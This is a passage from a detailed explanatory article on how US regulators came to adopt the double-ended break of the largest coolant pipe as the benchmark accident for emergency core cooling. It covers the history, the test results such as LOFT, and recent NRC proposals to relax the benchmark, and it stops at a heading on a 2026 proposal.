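In 1965, C. Rogers McCullough, a former chairman of the advisory committee, questioned whether this record applied to reactors. Ordinary vessels had been safe partly because their owners regularly inspected them and repaired flaws. Nuclear vessels lacked such inspections, and researchers had only recently begun to study how radiation changes steel. Larger reactors also needed thicker walls, which worried the committee.

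The issue became pressing when the committee reviewed Dresden II, a reactor proposed for rural Illinois. A General Electric representative told the committee that the containment could withstand a partial break in the vessel but not a complete one. The committee approved the reactor because it was far from large towns, but in November 1965 it wrote to the AEC asking for better fabrication and inspection of vessels. It also asked for designs for reactors near cities that would keep the core cool and trap most of the fission products even if the vessel failed. The letter annoyed industry officials, and a spokesman for Babcock and Wilcox, which made vessels, claimed that its efforts had reduced the possibility of a massive failure to zero.

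The AEC acted on the first request. Its staff required new vessels to be accessible for inspection, and in 1967 the AEC proposed detailed criteria to supplement the engineers' code. By 1968, the committee was satisfied that vessels had improved, but it had seen much less progress on designs that could cope with a rupture.

The vessel therefore stayed outside the design basis because of its quality, which engineers could improve and inspect but could not use to prove that a rupture was impossible. It was also left out for a practical reason, which was that emergency cooling water would have run out through a large hole in the vessel, so the plants then on sale would probably have failed the test. The same argument about quality could have excluded the main coolant pipes, and AREVA NP and EDF later used it to argue for that in Britain.

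### When the containment stopped being enough

Until 1966, the pipe break was mainly a test of the containment. Analysts assumed the fuel would melt and checked that the building would hold what came out. That year, Commonwealth Edison applied to build a third reactor at Dresden, and Consolidated Edison applied to build a second at Indian Point, 24 miles from New York City. The new Indian Point reactor would produce 916 megawatts of electricity, three times as much as the first.

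A larger core produces more decay heat, and manufacturers had not enlarged their containments in proportion. The advisory committee asked what would happen if the emergency cooling failed and the core melted. The molten fuel might go through the vessel and the concrete floor of the containment into the ground. Engineers nicknamed this the "China syndrome" because the fuel would presumably be heading towards China. The molten fuel might also cause a steam or chemical explosion that broke open the containment.

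This undermined the reasoning behind the maximum credible accident. Regulators had treated the containment as an independent barrier that would survive whatever happened to the fuel. If a meltdown could breach it, one broken pipe and a failure of the emergency cooling might be enough to cause a large radioactive release. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later recalled that the experts had counted on containment to prevent any consequences from even the worst accident. Now they had to argue that a severe accident was possible but very unlikely.

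The experts disagreed about what to do. Some members of the advisory committee wanted stronger containments and a wider variety of safety systems. Westinghouse offered a water-cooled "core catcher" below the vessel but did not treat it as a proven safeguard. General Electric wanted to make the emergency cooling so reliable that containment designers could assume it would work. Beck objected that safety needed independent defences of different kinds.

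The committee drafted a letter urging the AEC to seek ways for a reactor to withstand a core melt even without effective emergency cooling. In September 1966, the commissioners asked the committee not to send it. Walker reports that the commissioners feared the public would misunderstand the letter and the industry would be harmed, and that the AEC's staff considered such an accident highly unlikely. The commissioners offered to set up a task force instead, and the committee agreed after some of its members protested.

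The task force, chaired by William Ergen of Oak Ridge, concluded in 1967 that large plants needed a more reliable, high-capacity *emergency core cooling system*, the pumps, tanks and pipes that put water back on the fuel after a loss of coolant. Before 1966, the AEC had not required high-capacity emergency cooling, and some older plants had almost none. According to Wellock, the Ergen report endorsed the industry's solution, which was to make the system so redundant that a meltdown would no longer be credible. The AEC also redirected its research from molten cores to emergency cooling.

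A 1965 draft of the AEC's design criteria required the containment to survive even if the emergency cooling failed completely, but the 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin" to allow for such a failure. General Design Criterion 35, completed in 1971, required "abundant" emergency cooling after any loss of coolant, even with a single failure. The cooling system had to cope with breaks up to the double-ended rupture of the largest coolant pipe.

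The AEC had thus taken an accident it used to test the containment building and applied it to the emergency cooling pumps. The largest break is a natural choice for the building, where the amount and speed of the escaping steam matter most. It is less clearly the hardest case for the pumps, because after a small break the pressure in the reactor can stay too high for some of them to deliver water. General Electric had warned during the 1966 debate that the AEC's list overlooked small mishaps that could develop into serious accidents.

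The 1962 source term stayed in use for siting, although it assumed the melting that emergency cooling was now supposed to prevent. This is why designers still have to carry out two analyses that seem to contradict each other.

### The emergency cooling controversy

The AEC now depended on emergency cooling to prevent a meltdown, but it had little experimental evidence that the cooling would work. In 1963, it had planned a 50-megawatt reactor in Idaho, the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), in which researchers would deliberately cause a loss of coolant. The AEC hoped to have it ready by 1965, but the project fell behind schedule, and the AEC diverted money from it to developing breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they use.

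The smaller Semiscale tests in Idaho gave worrying results in early 1971. Researchers heated a nine-inch simulated core with electricity, let the water escape and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the coolant, and about 90% of it flowed out through the simulated break without reaching the core. The unsigned history *ECCS Integrity Questioned* cautions that the apparatus arguably did not reproduce the design or conditions of a power reactor. The tests showed one way emergency cooling could fail but could not establish whether it would fail in a full-sized plant.

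The AEC wanted to settle the matter quickly and quietly. In June 1971, it published interim criteria that emergency cooling systems had to meet. The criteria in effect limited how much heat a reactor could produce, and some utilities faced running their plants at lower power. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an activist group, sharply criticized the criteria, and some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared the group's reservations. A licensing board then announced that it lacked the information to approve new applications. To avoid repeating the dispute for every plant, the AEC opened a single national hearing in January 1972.

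The hearing took 135 days over a year and a half, and the transcripts filled more than 22,000 pages. The witnesses included staff and laboratory scientists from the AEC, representatives of the reactor manufacturers, and Henry Kendall, an MIT physicist who testified for the Union of Concerned Scientists. Morris Rosen of the AEC's regulatory staff doubted that the computer models were reliable enough to support licensing decisions. Philip Rittenhouse, a fuel specialist at Oak Ridge, questioned whether the criteria adequately accounted for fuel rods that swell as they overheat and obstruct the flow of water between them.

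The hearing also damaged the AEC's reputation. Press reports alleged that the agency had harassed employees who argued for strict standards and stopped research that cast doubt on emergency cooling. The NRC's *No Undue Risk*, a later official history, does not settle whether the AEC interfered, but acknowledges that safety research had to compete for money with more popular work on developing reactors, and that the staff lacked important information when they wrote the criteria.

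The AEC issued its final rule in January 1974. The rule set somewhat stricter limits than the interim criteria and required pessimistic assumptions where data were lacking. *ECCS Integrity Questioned* describes the revisions as small but important. Because of them, some manufacturers significantly changed their fuel, and one utility closed an older plant rather than upgrade it. Congress soon broke up the AEC, and the NRC took over its regulatory work in 1975. LOFT did not run its first large-break test with nuclear fuel until December 1978, almost five years after the rule.

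The hearing was mostly about whether emergency cooling would work after a large break, and the 1974 rule kept the double-ended break of the largest pipe as the upper limit.

### Physics, precedent and convenience

Physics did much to determine the size of the break, but administrative need was probably the main reason for adopting it, and precedent helped to keep it in place. If a coolant pipe can part instantly, the largest one will release water and steam fastest. The 1966 change was also necessary for a physical reason, because decay heat increases with a reactor's power. But the assumptions that a pipe could part instantly and that a vessel could not rupture were judgments about the quality of steel and welding, not conclusions from physics.

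Convenience mattered most between 1959 and 1962. Utilities wanted guidance, the Joint Committee wanted written criteria, and the staff needed a test they could apply to different plants. They negotiated the release fractions and borrowed a dose limit meant for workers. Their choice may still have been reasonable. Case-by-case review had led them to approve Elk River despite a dose they thought too high, and the probability estimates that followed in the mid-1960s were too inconsistent to provide an alternative.

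Precedent explains more of what happened after 1966. David Okrent, who chaired the advisory committee that year and later wrote a history of reactor safety, called the change in thinking a revolution. Walker, who wrote his history for the NRC, describes the shift in policy as gradual and without a formal break. The two views are compatible because the main protection against a large release changed from the containment to emergency cooling, while the AEC kept the same benchmark accident, which it already knew how to analyze.

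The AEC was also under commercial pressure to keep the existing benchmark. Orders for reactors were booming in 1966, and Walker writes that the AEC feared long licensing reviews could disrupt the market. A new benchmark would have required new analyses for plants already under review or construction. The AEC could instead ask the plants' owners to improve the emergency cooling, which several agreed to do, and keep issuing construction permits while it waited for the test results.

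## How does a plant show that it can survive the largest break?

The owner has to show by calculation that the fuel would stay coolable, because nobody can cut the largest pipe of a working plant as a test. The analyst tracks the water and the fuel temperature from the break until pumps can cool the core indefinitely. The most severe break is usually in a cold leg, one of the pipes that return water from the steam generators to the reactor vessel. Emergency water also enters through the cold legs, so some of it can escape through the break before it reaches the fuel.

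### The first five minutes

*Blowdown* lasts roughly 20 to 30 seconds. The pressure, normally about 155 times atmospheric pressure, drops almost at once to the point where water boils throughout the system. Flow through the core stalls or reverses, and steam surrounds and insulates the fuel rods. The chain reaction stops even without the control rods, because steam is too thin to slow down enough neutrons. But the fuel pellets are still far hotter than the cladding around them, and as their heat spreads outwards, the cladding can heat up by several hundred degrees within seconds.

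The falling pressure triggers signals that start the emergency pumps, and the diesel generators if the plant has lost outside power. The pumps and generators take time to reach full speed, so the first large flow comes from the *accumulators*, tanks of water under compressed nitrogen. Reactor pressure holds their valves shut until it falls below about 40 atmospheres, and then the tanks empty into the cold legs. The water enters the downcomer, the ring-shaped gap between the vessel wall and the core, where rising steam may at first sweep much of it out through the break.

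*Refill* begins when the steam has slowed enough for water to reach the bottom of the vessel. It lasts about ten seconds, according to Thermopedia, an online encyclopedia of heat transfer. The core is full of steam and gets very little cooling, so decay heat raises the fuel temperature by several degrees a second.

*Reflood* begins when the water reaches the bottom of the fuel rods. The cladding is too hot for water to wet it, so the rods cool from the bottom up as a "quench front" climbs behind the water level. After 10 to 20 seconds, about a quarter of the core is under water and the accumulators are empty. Nitrogen then rushes out of them and pushes a surge of water into the core. The surge can make enough steam to drive some of the water back out through the break. From then on, the pumps raise the water level by only a few centimetres a second.

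Steam from the quench front must pass through the steam generators to reach the break. The generators are still hot and boil any droplets the steam carries, which raises the pressure above the core and holds back the incoming water, an effect called *steam binding*. Water must build up in the downcomer until its weight overcomes this pressure. Meanwhile, the cladding near the top of the core keeps getting hotter until the approaching quench front sends up enough steam and droplets to cool it. The whole core should be under water 150 to 300 seconds after the break.

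All of this happens too fast for operators to help. *Large Break LOCA Analysis/Result* (Todreas, 2006) lists the usual assumption that they take no corrective action for ten minutes. Their main task comes during *long-term cooling*. The pumps first draw water from a storage tank. Before the tank is empty, the plant must switch them to the water that has collected in the containment sump, a pit in the floor. The pumps then circulate this water through heat exchangers and back to the core for as long as the decay heat lasts.

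### Five limits

Section 50.46 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, sets five limits on the calculated result.

| Quantity | Limit | Physical reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cladding temperature | No more than 2,200°F (1,204°C) anywhere | Above this, cladding becomes brittle much faster and may shatter when cold water reaches it |
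| Cladding oxidation | No more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point | Oxidised cladding loses the ductile metal that holds it together |
| Hydrogen | No more than 1% of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted | Hydrogen can burn or explode in the containment |
| Core shape | The core must remain coolable | Water has to flow between the rods |
| Long-term cooling | The core must stay at an acceptably low temperature for as long as its radioactivity requires | Decay heat continues long after reflood |

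The first three limits all concern the reaction in which hot zirconium, the main metal in the cladding, takes oxygen from steam, releasing hydrogen and heat. Each kilogram of zirconium that reacts produces about 44 grams of hydrogen, so for a core with 20 tonnes of cladding, the 1% limit allows about 9 kg of hydrogen.

The temperature and oxidation limits stand in for the fourth criterion. NRC's *Licensing Safety Analysis for Loss-of-Coolant Accidents*, a response to a petition from the fuel specialist Ralph Meyer, explains that the limits prevent the cladding from failing by brittle fracture. The fuel then stays in an array of rods, which is easier to cool than a pile of rubble.

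The surrogates are imperfect. NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) proposed new limits because researchers had found other ways in which cladding becomes brittle, including by absorbing hydrogen. The existing limits also don't stop fragments of heavily used fuel from escaping through burst cladding. Both limits were still in the regulations in July 2026. In its reply to Meyer, the NRC rejects the claim that they are adequate by themselves and relies on them together with a check of every operating plant, which its staff update each year.

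### Prescribed pessimism

The AEC's 1974 rule also prescribed how to calculate a loss of coolant. The details are in Appendix K, the Code of Federal Regulations' *ECCS Evaluation Models*, which has about 40 required or acceptable features by the NRC's count. The analyst must assume, among other things, that:

- The reactor has been running at 102% of its licensed power, to allow for measurement error. Since NRC's *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000), owners who can justify a smaller margin may use it.
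- Fission products give off 20% more decay heat than a draft standard of 1971 predicts for a reactor that has been running for ever.
- The cladding oxidises at the rate given by the Baker-Just equation, published in 1962, and never runs short of steam.
- All the emergency water injected while steam is sweeping through the downcomer is lost.
- A spot on a fuel rod that dries out during blowdown cannot return to efficient boiling until reflood, even if the calculation shows that it would.
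- While water rises through the core at less than an inch per second, only steam cools the fuel.
- The emergency cooling equipment suffers its most damaging single failure, such as a diesel generator that fails to start and leaves one set of pumps without power.

The last assumption differs between phases. While the pumps inject water from the tank, the assumed failure has to be in an active component, one that must move or switch on. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says that in the later recirculation phase it may also be a passive failure, such as a leaking seal.

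An analyst testing the containment looks for the highest pressure inside it, but for the emergency cooling analysis, Appendix K calls for a low containment pressure and requires the analyst to include every system that reduces it. Steam takes up more room at low pressure, so it escapes from the core less easily and slows the reflood.

The analyst must also test smaller breaks, because a slower leak may do more harm if it leaves the water in the core nearly still. Appendix K requires a range of break sizes, as well as lengthwise splits in the largest pipes. For each break, the analyst multiplies the calculated outflow by at least three factors between 0.6 and 1.0, and must try lower ones if the cladding temperature is still rising as the factor falls to 0.6.

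Mark Edward Leyse has disputed that the prescribed method is pessimistic throughout. He petitioned the NRC, claiming that the 2,200°F limit is too high and that both the Baker-Just equation and the newer Cathcart-Pawel formula underestimate the reaction between cladding and steam.

### What the decay heat multiplier does

The decay heat formula given earlier is a version of the Way-Wigner approximation, named after the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner. Take a reactor of 3,411 thermal megawatts, a common size for a large pressurised-water plant, that has run for a year at full power. One hour after shutdown, t is 3,600 seconds and T is about 31.6 million seconds:

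P / P₀ = 0.066 × [ 0.1944 − 0.0316 ] = 0.0107

The decay heat is therefore about 1.07% of full power, or 36.7 megawatts. (Some versions of the formula use 0.062 instead of 0.066, which gives about 34.5 megawatts.) If the water is already at its boiling point at atmospheric pressure, it takes 2.26 megajoules to turn each kilogram to steam.

| Assumption | Decay heat | Water boiled off |
|---|---|---|
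| One year at full power | 36.7 MW | 16.2 kg/s |
| The same, multiplied by 1.2 | 44.0 MW | 19.5 kg/s |
| Unlimited running time at 102% power, multiplied by 1.2 | 53.6 MW | 23.7 kg/s |

The multiplier alone adds 3.2 kg per second to the water the pumps must supply. With the longer running time and the extra 2% of power, the calculated heat is 46% higher than in the first row. The example only illustrates the size of the margin, because Appendix K applies the multiplier to the 1971 standard and not to this formula. Cold water would absorb some heat before boiling, so a little less would boil away.

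### Best estimate plus uncertainty

By 1988, researchers understood these accidents much better, and the NRC added a second method. The analyst may now describe the accident as realistically as possible, but must compare the calculation with experiments and estimate its uncertainty. The result must show "a high level of probability" that the plant stays within the limits. In the Federal Register (1988), the NRC accepted the 95th percentile as high enough, meaning that no more than 5% of the possible results would be worse. It acknowledged that the calculations are too complex to determine this probability with full mathematical rigour.

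Many analysts use random sampling to estimate how hot the fuel cladding could get. They choose a value for each uncertain input, such as the decay heat or the size of the gap between pellet and cladding, run the calculation, and repeat it with new values. The chance that 59 runs all miss the worst 5% of outcomes is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. The highest temperature among the 59 is therefore above the 95th percentile with about 95% confidence. This confidence covers only the uncertainties that the analysts knew about and included in the calculation.

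The NRC's main argument for the change was that Appendix K had become needlessly pessimistic. It restricted the power of some reactors and could lead designers to choose worse equipment and procedures because they were preparing for an unrealistic accident. One commenter objected that there was nothing wrong with large safety margins and that the NRC was acting only to save money. The NRC answered in its notice that safety factors exist to cover uncertainty and should shrink as the uncertainty does. This is reasonable, but a large margin also covers errors nobody has found yet.

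The same notice gives the example of Dougall-Rohsenow, a heat transfer formula permitted by Appendix K. Researchers had discovered that it could overestimate how well steam and water cool the fuel. The NRC removed it from the list of acceptable formulas but let owners keep using it in models they already had, because the other assumptions more than made up for the error. An owner loses this permission after changing the model in ways that lower the calculated peak temperature by 50°F or more.

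Owners must also report errors or changes to the NRC when they together shift the peak temperature by more than 50°F. Owners must add up the sizes of the shifts, whether up or down, because otherwise two large mistakes could cancel out and go unreported.

### What LOFT found

LOFT, the long-delayed test reactor in Idaho, ran six large-break tests with nuclear fuel. In *Review of LOFT Large Break Experiments*, Modro, Aksan and colleagues (1989) explain that the designers scaled the volume of each part to the reactor's power. The reactor held 7.6 cubic metres of coolant, compared with 347 at Trojan, a commercial plant in Oregon. One working loop represented three loops of a large plant. A second loop had fast-opening valves to simulate a severed pipe.

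| Test | Highest heat output per metre of rod | Coolant pumps | Measured peak | Calculated peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2-2 (1978) | 26 kW | Kept running | 516°C | Higher than measured |
| L2-3 (1979) | 39 kW | Kept running | 641°C | About 710°C, after the test |
| L2-5 (1982) | 40 kW | Stopped quickly | 804°C | 809°C, before the test |
| LP-LB-1 | 52 kW | Stopped quickly | 988°C | About 930°C, after the test |

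The cladding stayed at least 200°C below the limit in all four. The calculated peaks come from research programs meant to be realistic, so they don't directly measure how pessimistic Appendix K is.

In the first test, water rose through the core about 5.5 seconds after the break and quenched all the fuel, which none of the predictions had shown. The water leaving through the cold leg had begun to boil, so less of it could escape, while the pumps were still pushing cooler water into the vessel from the other loop. Leach and Linebarger conclude in *Analysis of LOFT Loss-of-Coolant Experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0* that this quench limited the fuel temperature in the first two tests, and that the models needed improvement even though their errors were on the safe side.

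An owner using Appendix K cannot count on such a quench. The researchers therefore designed L2-5 to prevent it, by disconnecting the pumps from the flywheels that normally keep them turning after a loss of power. The fuel became much hotter, as expected, but stayed about 400°C below the limit. The calculated peak was only 5°C too high, but this was partly luck, because the program predicted the peak much too early and missed a second quench from above.

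LP-LB-1 came closest to the limit. It used conditions from British licensing, with only half the pumped emergency water of an earlier test based on American rules. The calculation made after the test, using the actual starting conditions, gave a temperature about 60°C (108°F) too low. That error was on the unsafe side and more than twice the 50°F change that owners must report to the NRC. This is why a best estimate needs an allowance for uncertainty.

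The recorded peak temperatures were somewhat lower than bare rods would have reached, because researchers had attached the temperature sensors to the outside of the cladding, where they helped to cool it. Tests elsewhere confirmed that the early quench was real. Modro and colleagues give no correction for this cooling effect because researchers had not agreed on one.

### From a small reactor to a large one

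LOFT showed that a real nuclear core could go through blowdown, refill and reflood and end up cooled. It also revealed effects that the programs had left out. Only a small part of the emergency water escaped through the break, unlike in the Semiscale tests.

However, scaling by volume can't preserve everything. LOFT's fuel was 1.7 metres long, less than half the usual length. Height matters during reflood because a taller column of water in the downcomer pushes water into the core harder. LOFT also had less power per cubic metre of coolant in the core (124 megawatts, against 175 in a large plant). In a full-sized vessel, water can fall down one side of the wide downcomer while steam rises on the other, which is harder in a narrow gap. By 1988, researchers had run one full-scale test of this effect, without nuclear fuel. According to the Federal Register, it showed more margin than the small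 tests had suggested.

Analysts therefore use LOFT mainly to check their programs, and then use the programs to predict what a large plant would do. *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis for a Nuclear Power Plant* (2011) describes an international exercise that did this. The participants first calculated the uncertainty of their predictions for L2-5, which they could compare with measurements. Fourteen groups from ten countries then applied the lessons to Zion, a full-sized plant in Illinois. They could compare these results only with each other, because nobody has measured a large break in a full-sized reactor.

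### The debris that analysts overlooked

Long-term cooling requires the pumps to draw water from the sump. A jet from a broken pipe would tear insulation and paint off nearby surfaces, and the water would carry the debris to the screens that protect the pumps. If the screens clog, the pumps can lose suction and fail. In its early guidance, the NRC had designers assume that half of the screen area was blocked, whatever insulation the plant used. In 1985, the NRC replaced this assumption with an analysis of each plant's own debris, but did not require existing plants to do the analysis.

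On 28 July 1992, a relief valve opened accidentally at Barsebäck 2, a boiling-water reactor in southern Sweden that was restarting after maintenance. The steam was at less than half of normal operating pressure, yet it stripped mineral wool from the surrounding pipes. Water washed much of the wool into the pool that supplied the containment sprays and the emergency cooling. After about 70 minutes, two of the strainers in use were partly clogged, and the operators had to stop the spray pumps and flush the strainers backwards. The core was not damaged. Sweden shut down five of its older reactors until their owners fitted better strainers.

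The single-failure criterion gives little protection here, because the break itself can disable all the pumps meant to cope with it.

American plants also had strainer problems, including one at Limerick in Pennsylvania in 1995, after a relief valve stuck open. In 1996, the NRC told owners of boiling-water reactors to deal with the problem, and they installed much larger strainers. For pressurised-water reactors, the NRC began studying the sumps in 1996 but did not ask every owner for an analysis until 2004. Many owners then enlarged their screens more than tenfold.

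Larger screens did not solve the problem. Experiments showed that chemicals in the hot sump water could react with metal and insulation to form a gel that clogged the fibres on the screen. Fine debris could also pass through the screen and collect in the core. A thin mat of fibres packed with fine particles could block the flow more than a thick, loose one, so the break that tears off the most insulation may not be the worst one for the screen. The NRC closed its general study in 2019, 27 years after Barsebäck.

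## Is the largest break still the right benchmark?

Protecting a plant against its largest pipe break takes money, space and attention that its owner could use to guard against other accidents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission itself raised this objection in its 2005 proposal to relax the rules. It considered large breaks very rare, and warned that making reactors withstand them under pessimistic assumptions could weaken their defences against more likely accidents.

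Emergency diesel generators show how this can happen. A large break empties the reactor so fast that many plants needed generators that could reach full speed within about ten seconds. Operators tested them with repeated fast starts from cold, which wore out the engines, and in 1984 the NRC encouraged fewer of these tests. After an ordinary loss of offsite power, the plant can wait longer for the generator, and its reliability in starting matters more than its speed.

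### What the Reactor Safety Study found

The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known as WASH-1400, provided the first strong evidence against the benchmark. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led it. His team studied Surry, a pressurised-water reactor in Virginia, and Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania boiling-water reactor, where the steam for the turbine forms in the reactor itself.

For each initiating event, the team drew an *event tree*, which branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. They used *fault trees* to trace each system's failure back to the pumps, valves, power supplies and human errors that could cause it. They then multiplied the frequency of the initiating event by the probabilities along a branch to get the frequency of that sequence of events.

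The team's middle estimate for a pressurised-water reactor was one break wider than 6 inches every 10,000 years of operation, and one break between half an inch and 2 inches wide every 1,000 years. If emergency cooling failed equally often after both, small breaks would cause ten times as many core melts. Small breaks did contribute most to the frequency of core melting at Surry. At Peach Bottom, most of that frequency came from ordinary upsets, such as a turbine trip, after which the plant failed to shut down or to remove its decay heat. Overall, the team estimated one core melt in about 20,000 reactor-years.

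In 1978, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, because data were scarce and Rasmussen's team had struggled to quantify common-cause failures and human behaviour during an accident. In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it did not consider the overall risk estimate reliable.

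This criticism applies less to the ranking of the accidents than to the total, because an error that affects them all equally doesn't change their order. Two months after the NRC's statement, a stuck-open valve, in effect a small break, led to the accident at Three Mile Island.

### A tough pipe should leak first

The way pipes fail is another argument against the benchmark. The steel in the main coolant pipes stretches and tears slowly instead of shattering. When a crack grows through the wall, water leaks out while the remaining metal still holds the pipe together. The crack must grow much longer before the pipe can break, so operators should have time to notice the leak and shut the reactor down.

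To use this *leak-before-break* argument, an engineer calculates how long a crack must be to leak at ten times the rate the plant's instruments can detect. The engineer then shows that a crack twice as long would not break the pipe, even in a severe earthquake. The NRC does not accept the argument for every pipe, because corrosion can spread a crack around the inside of a pipe before any water leaks, and a sudden pressure surge can break a pipe without warning.

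General Design Criterion 4 requires designers to protect equipment from the mechanical effects of a broken pipe, including the whipping of the loose end and the force of the escaping jet. Owners had installed massive steel restraints and shields against these effects, which made it harder for workers to inspect the welds. The NRC amended the criterion to let designers leave these effects out, in 1986 for the main loops of pressurised-water reactors and in 1987 for other pipes that pass the leak-before-break test. But the NRC has not allowed owners to rely on leak-before-break when designing emergency cooling or containments, or when showing that equipment can survive accident conditions.

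Designers may therefore assume that a pipe is sound enough not to break and whip about, yet they must still provide enough emergency cooling water for its complete rupture. These assumptions are inconsistent as forecasts, but the rupture is defensible as a test load because the pumps and the containment protect against any large loss of coolant, including one through an opening that nobody analyzed. A pipe restraint protects against only one pipe breaking in one place.

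### Asking experts how often pipes break

No main coolant pipe has ever broken, so nobody can measure how often such breaks occur. The NRC counts only a few ruptures of passive parts that hold the reactor's coolant, all smaller than a 2-inch pipe. In the early 2000s, it therefore asked 12 specialists in pipe failure from industry, laboratories, consultancies and government agencies to estimate the frequency of loss-of-coolant accidents. It published the results in 2008 as *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies through the Elicitation Process*, or NUREG-1829.

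Some members of the panel first calculated failure frequencies for a few well-defined base cases, using operating records and fracture mechanics. In separate interviews, each expert compared other pipes and conditions with these cases and gave low, middle and high estimates. People tend to give ranges that are too narrow, so the organisers widened some of the experts' ranges.

The organisers pooled the answers using the geometric mean, which keeps one extreme answer from dominating. If one expert expects a break once in a million years and another once in 100 million, the geometric mean is once in 10 million. The arithmetic mean would be about once in 2 million, five times as often. The table gives pooled estimates for pressurised-water reactors, in breaks per million reactor-years.

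| Width of the opening | Middle estimate | High estimate (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| At least ½ inch | 3,900 | 23,000 |
| At least 3 inches | 3.4 | 61 |
| At least 7 inches | 0.31 | 6.1 |
| At least 14 inches | 0.012 | 0.58 |
| At least 31 inches | 0.0012 | 0.081 |

The smallest class includes ruptured steam generator tubes. The middle estimate falls by a factor of about three million from the smallest class to the largest.

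For large breaks, the experts disagreed more and were less sure of their own answers. The pooled high estimate is about 33 times the low estimate (the 5th percentile) for openings of half an inch or more, and more than 2,000 times for the largest breaks.

The gap between the panel's estimate and WASH-1400's is another reason for caution. WASH-1400's middle estimate for breaks wider than 6 inches was 100 per million reactor-years, about 300 times the panel's figure for 7 inches or more. Better materials and inspections may explain part of the difference, and the panel had 30 more years of operating records. But reactors haven't yet run long enough to show which figure is closer. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At WASH-1400's rate, they would have had two such breaks on average, and a roughly 14% chance of none.

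### The transition break size

The NRC wants to keep the full requirements for breaks up to a *transition break size* and apply lighter ones above it. Its staff started from the break size that would be exceeded only once in 100,000 reactor-years, according to the panel's high estimates. This gave a range of 6 to 10 inches for pressurised-water reactors, probably because different ways of pooling the panel's answers give different sizes. The staff then raised the figure to allow for errors in the estimates and for causes of failure that the panel had not considered.

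The staff studied earthquakes separately and calculated that a rare, strong earthquake would break a main coolant pipe only if a crack already ran about 30% of the way through the wall and 145 degrees around the pipe. An earthquake could also break the supports of a pump or steam generator, which might then tear the pipe. The staff estimated that this would happen about once in a million years at the two plants they studied, but warned that the result depends heavily on the plant.

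The staff based the exact transition break size on the layout of the pipes. In pressurized-water reactors, they set it at the flow area of the largest pipe attached to the main coolant pipes. The main coolant pipes are about 30 inches wide and have thick walls, while the attached pipes are much smaller. The surge line, which leads to the tank that controls the reactor's pressure, has an inside diameter of 10.1 to 11.2 inches. In boiling-water reactors, the staff chose the larger of the feedwater pipe and the pipe used to remove decay heat, which are typically 18 to 24 inches wide.

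The pipe's cross-sectional area counts only once, as if water escaped from one end. For an 11.2-inch surge line, the opening is about 0.064 square metres, or 1/14 of the double-ended break that sets the limit today. An opening of that size in a main coolant pipe would also stay within the design basis.

| | Up to the transition break size | Above it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Design basis accident | Beyond design basis, but the plant must still cope |
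| Additional failure | The most damaging single failure | None |
| Offsite power | Lost | May be available |
| Equipment credited | Safety-related only | Other equipment too, if operators could quickly connect it to onsite power (within about 30 minutes, for example) |
| Required confidence | 95% probability of meeting the limits | A realistic calculation with no allowance for uncertainty |

### A rule dropped and revived

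The 2005 proposal would have created a voluntary rule along these lines, Section 50.46a. In 2007, the Commission told its staff to allow only very small increases in risk and to consider better leak detection. The staff submitted a final draft in 2010, but the Commission never adopted it. The Fukushima accident in March 2011 shifted the NRC's attention to events beyond the design basis, and the agency formally discontinued work on the rule in 2016.

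The idea returned because plant owners want to use their fuel for longer. This raises its *burnup*, the energy taken from the fuel, measured in gigawatt-days per metric ton of uranium. The present limit is 62, averaged along a fuel rod. To go higher, owners would need uranium enriched beyond the present 5% of uranium-235, the isotope that splits most readily. POWER reports that they expect to ask for up to about 10%.

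High-burnup fuel can crumble in a loss-of-coolant accident. Gas pressure inside a hot fuel rod can make the cladding swell and burst. The AEC accepted some bursting when it wrote the 1974 rule, but expected the pellets to stay inside. Experiments in the early 1980s showed that used pellets could break into small pieces and slide into the swollen part of the rod, which raised the question of whether the pieces could get out.

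Researchers found in 2006 that fuel could crumble and escape from a rod. The NRC recounts tests at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, on rods with a burnup of up to 64 at the most heavily used point. The rods lost only about one pellet's worth of fuel. But when the Halden Reactor Project in Norway tested a segment at 91.5, a large amount escaped, and more than 40% of the fuel in the specimen had turned almost to powder. The NRC now thinks fuel can crumble and escape once its local burnup exceeds about 55. The present limit already allows burnup above that level, although in 2015 the staff saw no imminent safety concern.

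Escaped fuel fragments might settle on the grids that hold the fuel rods apart and heat the cladding from outside until it melts. In 2022, the Commission told its staff to address this problem in the rules for more highly enriched fuel. EPRI proposed using leak-before-break to show that operators would detect a leak and act before a large pipe could break. NEI and Westinghouse supported a version of this. But the NRC has approved leak-before-break only for pressurised-water reactors, so it would not have helped the owners of boiling-water reactors. The NRC chose the transition break size instead, partly because it could reuse the 2010 draft.

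It expects realistic calculations for large breaks to show little or no fuel escaping. NEI, Westinghouse and the French manufacturer Framatome also think such calculations could show that no high-burnup rods would burst.

Moving large breaks out of the design basis lowers the calculated temperature because the analyst may assume typical conditions, available outside power and no additional failure. It does not change how the fuel would behave in a real break. If those assumptions held in an accident, rods that burst in the older calculation would stay whole, but they might burst if a diesel generator also failed. The calculation could also give too low a temperature, as it did for LOFT's most severe test, and owners would no longer have to allow for such errors for breaks above the transition size.

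The proposal would also change what counts as a coolable core. An owner could try to show that fuel would stay cool even after escaping from its rods. The NRC thinks simple calculations may already be possible, but concedes that nobody has developed the models and tests needed for a detailed demonstration or set limits on how much fuel may escape. The Union of Concerned Scientists and two members of the public opposed any approach that allows fuel to escape, and another commenter wanted the NRC to wait for more research.

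### The 2026 proposal

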